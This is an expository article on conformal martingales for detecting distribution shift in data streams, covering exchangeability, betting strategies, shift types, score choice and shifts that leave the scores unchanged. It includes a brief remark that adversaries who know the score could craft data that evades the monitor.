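# Which Distribution Shifts a Conformal Martingale Can Detect

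## How a conformal martingale tests a stream, and the kinds of shift

A conformal martingale is a statistical test for data that arrive one observation at a time. It keeps a running measure of the evidence against the assumption that the data's order is random, and it is mainly used to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman introduced the idea in 2003 as an offshoot of conformal prediction, which turns any model's single answer into a set of answers with a known error rate. *Testing Randomness Online* (Vovk, 2021) reviews the theory and mentions its use in Microsoft Azure's anomaly detection for time series.

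The test gives each observation a score for how strange it looks, then keeps only that score's rank among the others. Alarms depend only on these ranks, which a large change in the data can shift a great deal or hardly at all.

### Exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable when its joint distribution is the same for every ordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) points out that draws without replacement from a finite collection are also exchangeable, even though they depend on each other. If a bag holds one red ball and one blue ball, drawing red first means the second must be blue, but the draws are exchangeable because red-blue and blue-red are equally likely.

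For an infinite stream, exchangeable data are nearly the same as independent and identically distributed (IID) data. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked one distribution at random and then drawn every observation independently from it. A sudden jump in the distribution, a slow trend, a seasonal cycle, or sorting the records breaks exchangeability.

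Conformal prediction guarantees depend on exchangeability because they are statements about ranks. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the hospital has recorded the model's error on 99 past patients who were not in the training data. Conformal prediction uses the 90th smallest of those errors as the margin on either side of the next prediction. If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, and for any shape of distribution. But if the hospital starts admitting patients whose stays are harder to predict, the new error will be among the ten largest more than 10% of the time, and the guarantee fails.

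### From observation to alarm

The martingale starts from the same ranks. When observation number $n$ arrives, a nonconformity score $s_n$ says how strange it is compared with the others. For the hospital this can be the absolute error of the prediction. For images of handwritten digits Vovk uses a ratio: the distance to the nearest image with the same label, divided by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The next step ranks the new score against the scores of a reference sample, and the result is the conformal p-value:

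$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i : s_i = s_n\}}{n}$$

Here $i$ runs over all $n$ scores, including the new one, and $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new score always ties with itself, so $\theta_n$ always has some effect, but the effect is small when $n$ is large.

Suppose the model's errors on four earlier patients were 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4 days, and its error on the new patient is 3 days. Of these five scores, one is larger than the new score, and the only one equal to it is the new score itself. If the draw of $\theta$ is 0.4, the p-value is (1 + 0.4)/5 = 0.28. If the new error had been larger than the other four, the p-value would have been between 0 and 0.2.

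Now comes the bet. A bettor starts with wealth 1 and, before seeing each p-value, chooses a betting function: a non-negative function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1 whose average value is 1. Once the p-value is known, the wealth is multiplied by $f(p)$. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use the linear bet

$$f(p) = 1 + e(p - 0.5)$$

with $e$ equal to −1, 0 or 1. Choosing $e = -1$ is a bet on small p-values, $e = 1$ a bet on large ones, and $e = 0$ means sitting out. With $e = -1$ and $p = 0.28$ the multiplier is 1 + 0.22, and the wealth rises from 1 to 1.22. With $e = 1$ it would have dropped to 0.78. In online testing the new patient then joins the reference sample, and the next score ranks among six. (With a fixed reference sample, which never grows, successive p-values are no longer independent.)

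The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold fixed in advance, say 100. The linear bet can multiply wealth by at most 1.5 per observation, so it needs at least 12 observations to reach 100. If every p-value were 0.28, it would need 24.

The bettor usually does not know which $e$ to choose. Vovk and colleagues handle this with a scheme called the Simple Jumper, which splits the starting wealth equally over the three values of $e$ and, before each bet, pools 1% of every account and shares it out equally again. The first p-value never changes the total, because the $e = 1$ account loses whatever the $e = -1$ account gains. But after a first p-value of 0.28, the accounts for $e = -1$, 0 and 1 hold 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, and a second p-value of 0.28 brings the total to 1.03. The scheme loses some money on the wrong value of $e$ while it finds out which way the p-values lean, and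 then puts more money on the right one.

Papers differ over the direction of the p-value. Vovk's review counts the scores larger than the new one, as in the formula above, so a small p-value means a strange observation. P-values below follow this convention. Vovk and colleagues instead use conformity scores, where a high score means a typical observation, and count the smaller ones. A small p-value still means a strange observation, provided the score measures typicality. But one of their conformity scores is the signed error, label minus prediction, which gives strange labels p-values near 0 if they are far below the prediction and near 1 if they are far above it. Replacing $p$ by $1 - p$ and flipping the sign of $e$ converts between opposite directions. The Simple Jumper's wealth is the same either way, since it treats $e = 1$ and $e = -1$ alike, but a bettor who bets only on small p-values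 has to get the direction right. Angelopoulos and colleagues also treat ties slightly differently, counting the new score in full (in effect $\theta = 1$), which makes their p-values slightly too large and the test slightly conservative.

### What a large or small wealth means

Under exchangeability, the randomised online p-values are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. They are uniform because the newest score is equally likely to hold any rank. They are independent because reordering the earlier observations does not change the newest p-value, while the previous p-value depends only on the order of those observations.

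Betting against independent uniform numbers is a fair game, meaning that the expected wealth after the next bet equals the present wealth, whatever the bettor has seen so far. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality uses it to limit false alarms. Suppose the bettor starts with wealth 1 and stops on first reaching 1/α. Because the game is fair, the average wealth cannot rise above 1, so the probability of reaching 1/α, times 1/α, is at most 1. The probability is therefore at most α. For a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

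Although the bets are fair on average, someone who always uses $e = -1$ against uniform p-values typically loses about 4% of their wealth per observation in the long run. Rare lucky runs offset these losses in the average. Vovk shows both growth and loss with 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. In their original order, a more elaborate bet on small p-values ended with a wealth of 4.71 × 10<sup>18</sup>. After a random shuffle, which makes any dataset exchangeable, the same procedure ended at 0.0142.

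A conformal martingale discards the data and bets on ranks because this loss of information makes a test possible. Exchangeability does not specify the distribution of the next observation, so a bettor who saw the full data would need a bet that is fair under every distribution, and the only such bet is no bet. Vovk's formal version is that, with respect to the full data, the only processes that are martingales under every exchangeable distribution are constants.

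A conformal martingale can miss a shift because exchangeability implies uniform p-values, but not the reverse. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, notes that if a change leaves the score distribution unchanged (a score-invariant shift), the p-values stay independent and uniform, and no bet on them has a positive expected gain, however drastic the change in the data. Low wealth may therefore mean that the data are exchangeable, or that the score or the bet failed to detect a change.

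Vovk interprets a martingale's wealth using Harold Jeffreys's scale of evidence, on which wealth above 100 is decisive evidence against exchangeability and wealth below 1 supports exchangeability. Ville's inequality justifies the top of the scale, but the bottom seems too generous. Wealth below 1 means only that one betting strategy lost money on one set of ranks, and a different strategy or set of ranks might still reveal a shift.

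### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the label $Y$ factors in two ways, as $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ or as $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, uses the example of predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The example can be extended to a change in any of the four factors.

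| Shift | What changes | What must stay the same | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $X$ | $Y$ given $X$ | Younger patients arrive, and the risk at each age is as before |
| Label shift | Frequencies of $Y$ | $X$ given $Y$ | Sepsis becomes more common, and septic patients have the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | $Y$ given $X$ | Nothing in particular | A new strain raises the risk for children |
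| Class-conditional shift | $X$ given $Y$ | Nothing in particular | A new strain gives septic patients different symptoms |

These categories overlap more than the table indicates. Suppose half the patients are over 65 and have a 10% risk of sepsis, while the rest have a 2% risk. Then 6% of all patients develop sepsis, and 83% of those are over 65. If the share of over-65s falls to a fifth and both risks stay the same, the sepsis rate drops to 3.6%, and only 56% of septic patients are over 65. This pure covariate shift has therefore also changed the label frequencies and the distribution of $X$ given $Y$.

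Label shift can also produce a concept shift, as the table defines it. Suppose 80% of septic patients and 20% of other patients have a fever, and the sepsis rate rises from 10% to 30%. The probability that a feverish patient is septic then rises from 31% to 63%, even though the fever rate within each group is unchanged. A plain conformal martingale tests exchangeability as a whole, so an alarm doesn't identify which part of the joint distribution changed. Identifying that part requires additional methods.

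### Which way the causes run

Whether a change is more naturally treated as covariate shift or label shift depends on whether the inputs determine the label or the label determines the inputs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) draw this distinction in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Their example of inputs that determine the label is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Predicting sepsis risk from age is similar. In these problems the stable mechanism is $Y$ given $X$, which can stay the same when the mix of card users or patients changes.

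In diagnosis, causation runs the other way, because the disease produces the symptoms. The same is true of digit recognition. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) describes a person who intends to write a 7, and the intention causes the movements that produce the image. Here $X$ given $Y$ is the stable mechanism. If people start writing more 7s without writing them differently, the result is a label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems where inputs determine labels, and label shift (which they call prior probability shift) only for problems where labels determine inputs. The definitions in the table drop that restriction, partly because real problems are often mixed. For example, in a sepsis model that uses both age and temperature, age contributes to the disease and temperature results from it.

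The causal split also creates the worst confusion of terms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call inconsistent terminology "a disservice to the field", but they define concept shift in two ways, as a change in $Y$ given $X$ where inputs determine labels and as a change in $X$ given $Y$ where labels determine inputs. Later authors tend to pick one. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, works with digits and uses the term for a change in $X$ given $Y$, giving new variants of Covid-19 and new strains of flu as examples. Prinster and colleagues use it for a change in $Y$ given $X$, as does a more recent paper on spotting unusual inputs, *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*.

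In the fever example, sepsis becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. This is a concept shift as Prinster and colleagues use the term, but not as Vovk uses it. A test for concept shift that raises no alarm is therefore correct under Vovk's definition but misses the change under Prinster's. Below, concept shift means a change in $Y$ given $X$, and class-conditional shift means a change in $X$ given $Y$, even though Vovk's title calls the latter concept shift.

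## How much of a shift the score lets through

A conformal martingale bets only on the ranks of the scores, so it can detect a shift only through the resulting change in the distribution of the scores. That change may be as large as the change in the data distribution, smaller, or zero.

For the model that predicts hospital stays, let a patient's residual be the actual stay minus the predicted stay, in units of the model's usual error. At first the residuals follow a standard normal distribution. Then a new discharge policy keeps patients in longer, which raises the mean residual from 0 to 1 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. The mix of patients does not change, so this is a pure concept shift, and the residual is unrelated to age or any other recorded detail. The hospital could score patients by the signed residual, the absolute residual, or something unrelated such as age.

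### Measuring what the score keeps

The standard measure of the difference between two distributions starts from the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, which is the density of an observation after the change divided by its density before. In the hospital, $L(r) = e^{r - 1/2}$ for a residual $r$. A residual of 2 is 4.5 times as likely after the policy change as before, and a residual of 0 is only 0.61 times as likely. The KL divergence is the average of $\log L$ over post-change data (all logarithms here are natural):

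$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\log L(X)]$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions before and after the change. In the example it is the average of $r - 1/2$ when $r$ has mean 1, which is 0.5. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, use this measure to work out what a score costs. Their Proposition 2.7 concerns an idealised p-value, which ranks the new score against the whole pre-change distribution instead of a finite sample from it. For any score $s$,

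$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{p-values after} \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{scores after} \,\|\, \text{scores before}) \le \mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)$$

The two ends are equal only if an observation's score determines its likelihood ratio. The proposition assumes that the KL divergence of the raw data is finite and that the change does not produce observations that were impossible before.

The equality on the left means that ranking loses no information. When a score is ranked against the whole pre-change distribution, its p-value gives its position in that distribution, so a p-value of 0.03 puts the score at the 97th percentile. Anyone who knows the distribution can recover the score from this position. Random tie-breaking loses no information either, because it adds the same noise before and after the change.

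All the loss happens earlier, when the score gives the same number to observations with different likelihood ratios. Residuals of +1 and −1 have the same absolute value, but their likelihood ratios are 1.65 and 0.22. The two residuals were equally common before the change, so an absolute residual of 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, the average of the two ratios. With this score, a stay one unit longer than predicted counts as slight evidence against the new policy, although the signed residual is evidence for it.

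The proof applies this averaging to every value of the score. KL divergence is also the pre-change average of $L \log L$. Because that function is convex, averaging $L$ before applying it never gives a larger result than averaging afterwards. For the pair +1 and −1, averaging first gives −0.06 and averaging afterwards gives 0.24. Over residuals of every size, the absolute residual keeps a KL divergence of about 0.163 and loses 0.337, which is the evidence in the sign. For example, half of the residuals of size 1 are positive before the change, and 88% are positive afterwards.

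Real p-values use a finite number of past scores, so they only approximate these positions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas bound the error for continuous scores in online testing. If $T$ observations precede the change, each of the first $r$ p-values after it lies within $(2r+1)/T$ of its ideal position, plus the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution of scores and the true one. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $r = 18$, the first term is 0.037 and the second is typically about 0.03. With $T = 100$, the first term alone is 0.37, so the bound guarantees little.

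### From information to waiting time

KL divergence matters to a bettor because it is the highest average growth rate of log wealth. Suppose the p-values after the change have density $h$ and the bettor uses the betting function $f$. The average gain in log wealth per observation is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, \text{uniform}) - \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, f)$$

The second term is the loss from a poor bet, and it is zero when $f = h$. For the signed residual, the best betting function maps each p-value to the likelihood ratio of the residual that produced it. For example, a residual of 2 has a p-value of 0.023, and the best bet multiplies the wealth by 4.5.

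An alarm at false-alarm level α needs a log wealth of log(1/α). At a growth rate of KL per observation this takes about

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

observations. For α = 0.05 the wealth has to reach 20, whose logarithm is 3.0. The table gives the resulting delays, with one extra score that records only whether the patient stayed longer than predicted.

| Score | KL divergence kept | Observations to reach a wealth of 20 |
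|---|---|---|
| Signed residual | 0.5 | 6 |
| Sign of the residual | 0.256 | 12 |
| Absolute residual | 0.163 | 18 |
| Age | 0 | Never, except by luck |

With the score based on the sign of the error, the half of patients who stay longer than predicted before the change all tie for the highest score, and random tie-breaking spreads their p-values evenly between 0 and 0.5. After the change, 84.1% of patients have p-values in that range. The best bet therefore multiplies the wealth by 1.683 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.317 when it is above, and the average gain in log wealth is 0.841 × log 1.683 + 0.159 × log 0.317, or about 0.26. This yes-or-no score is therefore more useful for detecting this shift than the absolute error.

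Age retains none of the shift because its distribution is the same before and after the policy change, so the shift is score-invariant for age. If the hospital instead began admitting younger patients and the distributions of the residuals did not change, age would be the useful score and neither residual would retain any of the shift.

These delays also assume the best bet. The linear bet with $e = -1$ gains only about 0.21 per observation on the signed residual's p-values, so it would need about 14 observations. The score preserves the whole shift here, so the extra delay comes entirely from the bet.

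The formula is a first-order approximation of an average, and individual streams vary a lot. With the signed residual, for example, the log wealth after six observations has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The formula also assumes many pre-change observations, a bettor who knows the post-change distribution, and a wealth of 1 when the change arrives, although a long-running martingale has usually lost most of its wealth by then.

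Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show how the formula changes without that knowledge. They build a detector that starts a new bet at every observation and learns the post-change distribution of ranks as it goes. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, its delay is about log T/KL, where T is again the number of observations before the change. The log T arises because the detector doesn't know when the change will come and has to divide its starting stake among all possible starting times. The bet that starts at the right moment holds a little less than 1/T of the stake and must first multiply it by about T. If instead the average number of observations before a false alarm must exceed a set minimum, the delay is about the logarithm of that minimum divided by KL. For late changes, no detector with the same guarantees can improve on either rate to first order.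 Both delays are divided by KL, so a score that keeps a third of the evidence still makes the wait about three times as long.

Actual delays can be much longer than log(1/α)/KL. In one of their simulations, the mean of a standard normal stream rises by 1.2 after 1,000 observations, which gives a KL divergence of 0.72 and a predicted delay of about 4 observations at α = 0.05. A simpler version of their detector, with a fixed score and a fixed bet, had a median delay of 37. Most of the gap arises because splitting the stake raises the log wealth needed from 3 to about 13, and because the fixed bet gains only about 0.28 of the available 0.72 per observation. An ordinary martingale with the same bet raised no alarm within 5,000 observations of the change in any of 50 streams. The formula is therefore better for comparing scores than for predicting delays.

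### The score that detects best

The signed residual does well because it puts residuals in the same order as their likelihood ratios. In *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove that ordering by likelihood ratio is best in general. They consider a test that rejects exchangeability when a single conformal p-value is at most α. If the earlier observations come from $P_0$ and the newest comes from $P_1$, the likelihood ratio is the score that gives the highest chance of rejection. They call this the conformal Neyman–Pearson lemma, after the classical result that the most powerful test between two known distributions rejects for large likelihood ratios.

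The proof reduces the conformal problem to the classical one of testing which of two distributions an observation came from. The average rank of a post-change score depends on the probability that it exceeds a randomly drawn pre-change score. Each cut-off on the score defines a test, and this probability is the average power of those tests when the cut-offs are drawn from the pre-change scores. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test at every false-alarm rate, so it also maximizes this probability.

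In the hospital, a post-change signed residual exceeds a random pre-change one with probability 0.76. The probability is 0.64 for absolute residuals and 0.5 for age. With many past patients, a single test at the 5% level detects a post-change patient 26% of the time with the signed residual, 17% with the absolute residual and 5% with age.

The likelihood ratio is the best score by both power and KL divergence, but the two measures can rank other scores differently. The sign of the residual keeps more KL divergence than the absolute residual, but it gives only 8% of post-change patients a p-value below 0.05, because it spreads its evidence evenly over all the p-values from 0 to 0.5. A single test at the 5% level uses little of that evidence, while a martingale can accumulate it through many small gains.

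The lemma depends on how the score orders the observations. Any strictly increasing function of the likelihood ratio gives the same ranks and works equally well, so the plain residual can replace $e^{r-1/2}$. For the proposition, only the information in the score matters. If stays became shorter and the mean residual fell to −1, the signed residual would still keep the full 0.5, but the p-values would crowd towards 1, so a test that looks for small p-values would miss the change. A martingale can detect the change if it also bets on large p-values. A bettor who doesn't know the direction can put half the stake on each, which lowers log wealth by at most log 2, equivalent to between one and two extra observations in this example.

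Dandapanthula and Ramdas derive the same score from betting. Suppose a bettor makes a single bet directly on the newest observation's score, and the bet must be fair under exchangeability. When only that observation comes from $P_1$, the bet with the highest average gain in log wealth multiplies the stake by the observation's likelihood ratio, divided by the average likelihood ratio of all the observations including the new one. With many pre-change observations, that average is close to 1, so the multiplier is nearly the likelihood ratio and the average gain is close to the KL divergence of the raw data.

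The lemma covers one p-value at a time, and other work extends it. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves, for whole streams of binary data, a limit on how far a conformal martingale with the likelihood-ratio score can fall behind a bettor who knows both distributions and bets on the data directly. For the related task of estimating when a past change occurred, *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) proves a second lemma, showing that the best score compares the likelihood of the whole sequence under two candidate change times.

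All of these results assume that the likelihood ratio is available, but in practice it has to be estimated. *ARC* (2026), which is also about locating changes, notes that no existing result bounds how much a poor estimate reduces precision. For detection, the proposition gives a partial answer. The loss is the KL divergence of the raw data minus that of the estimated scores, but computing it requires knowing both distributions.

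### Predicting well and detecting well

Most monitoring systems reuse the score that produces their prediction sets instead of using a likelihood ratio. Hallberg Szabadváry explains why that score can be poor at detection. The ideal score for prediction is the density of the label given the inputs, because it gives the tightest prediction sets. He calls this density the predictive oracle and the likelihood ratio the detection oracle.

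In the hospital the predictive oracle orders patients exactly as the absolute residual does, since the normal density falls evenly on both sides of the prediction. The absolute residual is therefore the best of these scores for prediction, and its 90% interval runs from 1.64 units below the prediction to 1.64 above, but it keeps only a third of the evidence about the new policy. The signed residual keeps all of the evidence, but its 90% interval would have an upper end 1.28 units above the prediction and no lower end, which is useless for planning beds.

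A prediction score has to separate a patient's true stay from the other stays that patient might have had, so the pre-change distribution alone determines which one is best. A detection score has to separate post-change patients from pre-change ones, so the best one also depends on the shift. Suppose the policy left the mean residual at 0 and doubled the standard deviation. The likelihood ratio would then be $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{3r^2/8}$, which rises with the size of the residual whatever its sign. The absolute residual would therefore be the ideal detection score, keeping the full KL divergence of 0.81 and detecting a post-change patient 33% of the time in a single test at the 5% level. The signed residual would also keep 0.81, but its evidence would be split between very small and very large p-values, and the same test would detect the patient only 21% of the time.

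A hospital can build its intervals from one score and run its martingale on another. The martingale's score affects how long bad intervals stay in use. After the original policy change, intervals extending 1.64 units either side of the prediction cover only 74% of patients instead of 90%. By the idealised formula, a martingale takes 18 patients to detect the change if it uses the absolute residual and 6 if it uses the signed residual.

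## Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

Patients' ages carry no evidence of the new discharge policy, because the policy does not affect age. More surprisingly, the ideal score for prediction can also lose all evidence of a shift, even a very large one. Hallberg Szabadváry showed this in January 2026 with a construction for normally distributed data.

He calls a pair of distributions A-cryptic, where A is the score, if the p-values stay independent and uniform when the data switch from the first distribution to the second. Every score-invariant shift meets this definition. A follow-up paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), gives a short proof. If the observations are independent and their scores all have the same distribution, the scores are IID and therefore exchangeable, so their p-values are independent and uniform. The proof holds wherever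 in the stream the data distribution changes.

### A line of invisible shifts

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$, and correlation $\rho$. Given $X = x$, the label $Y$ is then normal with mean

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X)$$

and variance $(1-\rho^2)\sigma_Y^2$. The score is the true conditional density of $Y$ given $X$ before the change, so a high score means a typical label. Because the variance is the same for every $x$, the score depends only on the size of the residual $y - m(x)$.

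Now let the two means move by $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_Y$, while the variances and the correlation stay the same. The mean of $Y$ at a given $x$ becomes

$$m(x) + \Delta_Y - \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,\Delta_X$$

so every residual from the old prediction moves by the same amount on average. That amount is zero when

$$\Delta_Y = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,\Delta_X$$

The means can therefore move any distance along this line without changing the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, the residuals or the scores. This is a pure covariate shift. Any other change in the means gives the residuals a non-zero average, which makes them larger and changes the scores.

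Hallberg Szabadváry simulated both cases with initial means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 1/2, so the distribution of the scores stays the same if the mean of $Y$ moves half as far as the mean of $X$. Each stream had 10,000 observations before the change and 10,000 after. When the means moved to (2, 2), which is off the line, the wealth of the Simple Jumper rose above 10<sup>255</sup>. When they moved to (20, 10), which is on the line, the wealth only declined, even though the two clouds of points did not overlap. The KL divergence of the raw data is 2.7 for the smaller move and 200 for the larger one. The scores keep about a tenth of the divergence for the smaller move and none of it for the larger one.

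A real shift would rarely put the means exactly on the line, but one that puts them close to it is almost as hard to detect with the conditional-density score. Suppose the means move to (20, 10.09), which changes the average residual by a tenth of its standard deviation. The score's KL divergence is then only about 0.000025. By the idealised formula, a martingale with the best possible bet would need about 120,000 observations to reach a wealth of 20, compared with about 600 using the signed residual.

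### Observations with equal scores

The line is a special case of a simple argument that applies to any fixed score. The distribution of the data has two parts: the distribution of the scores, and, for each score $a$, the distribution $P_a$ of the observations that have that score. The probability of any event $E$ is

$$P(E) = \int P_a(E)\, dP_S(a)$$

where $P_S$ is the distribution of the scores. A shift can replace every $P_a$ with any other distribution over the same observations. $P_S$ stays the same, so the p-values stay uniform.

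With the absolute residual, for example, a stay two days longer than predicted has the same score as a stay two days shorter. Suppose that under a new policy, every patient who would have left some number of days before the predicted date now leaves that many days after it. The absolute residuals don't change, so the martingale cannot detect the shift, even though every stay is now longer than predicted, by 0.8 units on average. This concept shift has a KL divergence of 0.69, larger than the 0.5 of the original discharge policy.

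Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrates the argument on images. He trained a simple classifier to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 92.6% accuracy, and used the classifier's confidence in its best answer as the score. For each digit in a test stream, he found the five handwritten letters with the closest scores and replaced the digit with one of them at random. A martingale behaved just as it did on the digits when run on the resulting stream of letters, but its wealth grew exponentially on letters drawn without this matching.

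The matching approximates an exact recipe. Given a distribution with density $t$ to which the data might move, the closest invisible shift has density

$$q^*(z) = t(z)\,\frac{p_S(s(z))}{t_S(s(z))}$$

where $s(z)$ is the score of observation $z$, and $p_S$ and $t_S$ are the densities of the scores before the change and under $t$. A letter whose score is twice as common among digits as among letters gets twice the weight. (If the score is the likelihood ratio between $t$ and the old distribution, the recipe simply returns the old distribution, so no part of that particular shift can hide.)

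In the normal example with a correlation of 0.8, Hallberg Szabadváry applied the recipe to a shift of the means from (0, 0) to (9, −2). The resulting data keep the new inputs, and nearly all their labels fall below the old prediction, but the sizes of the errors have the same distribution as before. A martingale exceeded 10<sup>308</sup>, the largest number the computer could store, on data drawn directly from the new distribution. It never raised an alarm on the data produced by the recipe.

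In January he had asked which scores allow such shifts, and suggested that they might be rare or impossible for flexible models such as random forests and neural networks. The equal-score argument largely answers this question for shifts that are exactly invisible under a fixed score, since they exist whenever different observations share scores often enough. Random forests allow them because a forest gives the same prediction to every patient within a small region of the inputs. Two patients in that region who stay equally long therefore have equal residuals, and replacing one with the other changes no score.

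Someone who wants to evade the monitor does not have to rely on such a shift occurring by chance. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that adversaries who know the score can choose data the way he chose the letters. This attack targets the system that checks whether the data have changed, whereas ordinary adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a classifier give wrong answers.

### Covariate shifts and the noise level

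The move to (20, 10) leaves the distribution of the conditional-density score unchanged because the noise in $Y$ is the same for every $x$. If $Y$ is continuous, every pure covariate shift leaves the distribution of another score unchanged, whatever the noise. That score is the conditional distribution function $F(y \mid x)$, the probability that a label at $x$ is at most $y$. A label at $x$ has, for example, a 30% chance of falling in the lowest 30% of the label distribution at $x$, so $F(Y \mid x)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for every $x$, and therefore for any mix of inputs.

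The conditional density lacks this property when the noise varies. If $Y$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the logarithm of the score is, up to a constant,

$$-\log \sigma(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}R^2$$

where $R$ is the residual divided by $\sigma(x)$, which is standard normal for every $x$. The first term depends on $x$, so a shift towards noisier inputs lowers the scores. Only covariate shifts that leave the distribution of $\sigma(X)$ unchanged stay invisible.

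Suppose half of the hospital's patients are over 65, and their residuals have twice the standard deviation of the younger patients' residuals. Then the share of over-65s rises to 80%. The table shows the share of patients with a p-value below 0.1, which equals the share whose stay falls outside a 90% prediction interval built from that score.

| Score | Under 65 | Over 65 | All patients before | All patients after |
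|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 0.9% | 19.1% | 10% | 15.5% |
| Conditional density | 5.9% | 14.0% | 10% | 12.4% |
| Absolute residual divided by $\sigma(x)$ | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For any one patient, all three scores rate a possible stay as stranger the further it is from the prediction. They differ only in how they compare patients with each other, and this difference alone determines whether the shift can be detected.

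In the last row, the score is independent of $X$, which makes the shift undetectable and coverage the same at every $x$. Laplante (2026) proves in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* that, for IID data, coverage is the same at every $x$, at every level and for every sample size, if and only if the score is independent of $X$. Every pure covariate shift is also undetectable if and only if this condition holds. If the score is independent of $X$, a new mix of inputs cannot change its distribution. Otherwise, scores exceed some cut-off more often at some inputs than at others, and a shift towards those inputs raises the share of scores above it.

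Laplante proposes a correction that makes any score approximately independent of $X$ by replacing it with its estimated percentile among observations with the same $x$. In the hospital example, applying the correction to the absolute residual ranks observations in the same order as the score in the last row. A hospital that adopts it to even out coverage therefore loses most of its martingale's ability to detect covariate shift. This matters little if the hospital cares only about coverage, because coverage within a group equals coverage after a covariate shift that leaves only that group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) uses this equivalence to build prediction sets that keep their coverage under every covariate shift in a chosen class.

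### Whether invisible shifts are harmless

Hallberg Szabadváry argues that shifts that a martingale cannot detect generally leave the predictions sound. A 90% prediction set misses the true label when the p-value is at most 0.1, which happens one time in ten if the p-values are uniform. Uniform p-values therefore keep the coverage at 90% as well as keeping the martingale from growing, and the same holds at every other level. In his simulation, the intervals were also as narrow after the move to (20, 10) as before it. He concludes that martingales test for the shifts that disturb the p-values and therefore the guarantees.

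This argument is correct for the overall coverage of prediction sets built from the same score that the martingale uses. In the experiment with letters, the score was the classifier's confidence, which does not involve the true label, so uniform p-values guarantee nothing about the labels. The classifier can only answer with a digit, so its answers on the letters are wrong, but its confidence is the same as before.

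Even with the right score, overall coverage can hide a change in who is covered. Suppose half of the patients are planned admissions, whose absolute errors are uniform between 0 and 1 day, and half are emergencies, whose errors are uniform between 0 and 2 days. The threshold $t$ for 90% coverage lies between 1 and 2 and satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{t}{2} = 0.9$$

so it is 1.6 days. Intervals of this size cover 100% of planned admissions and 80% of emergencies. Then the hospital reorganises its wards, and the two groups swap error distributions. The pooled errors have the same distribution as before, the threshold is still 1.6 and the overall coverage is still 90%. But the intervals now cover 80% of planned admissions and 100% of emergencies, and no bet on the pooled p-values has a positive expected gain.

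Someone who looked at groups and errors together would notice the swap almost immediately. Half of the planned admissions now have errors above 1 day, which never happened before, so about one patient in four is proof of a change. Ranking each patient only within their own group would also reveal the swap.

If overall coverage is 90%, coverage for a group that makes up half of the patients can fall no lower than 80%, which happens when the group accounts for all the misses. For smaller groups, coverage can fall to 50% for a fifth of the patients and to zero for a tenth, without any change in the pooled scores.

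Uneven coverage is common even without a shift. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses and found that standard conformal bands under-covered 44% of high-risk subgroups. Calibrating each subgroup separately raised this to 71%, and on one rare subgroup the band shrank to a fifth of its width and missed the patients. To check for uneven coverage, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether the prediction set will contain the label. If the classifier does better than always answering 90%, coverage varies with the inputs. In the swap example, this check would raise a warning both before and after the change, since coverage was uneven all along.

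Coverage also measures little about the direction of errors. If every patient stays longer than predicted but the errors keep the same sizes, the interval of 1.64 units either side still covers 90% of patients, but all the misses are now patients who stay longer than its upper limit. A hospital that plans its beds from the predictions will run short, and neither its coverage figures nor its martingale will show the problem.

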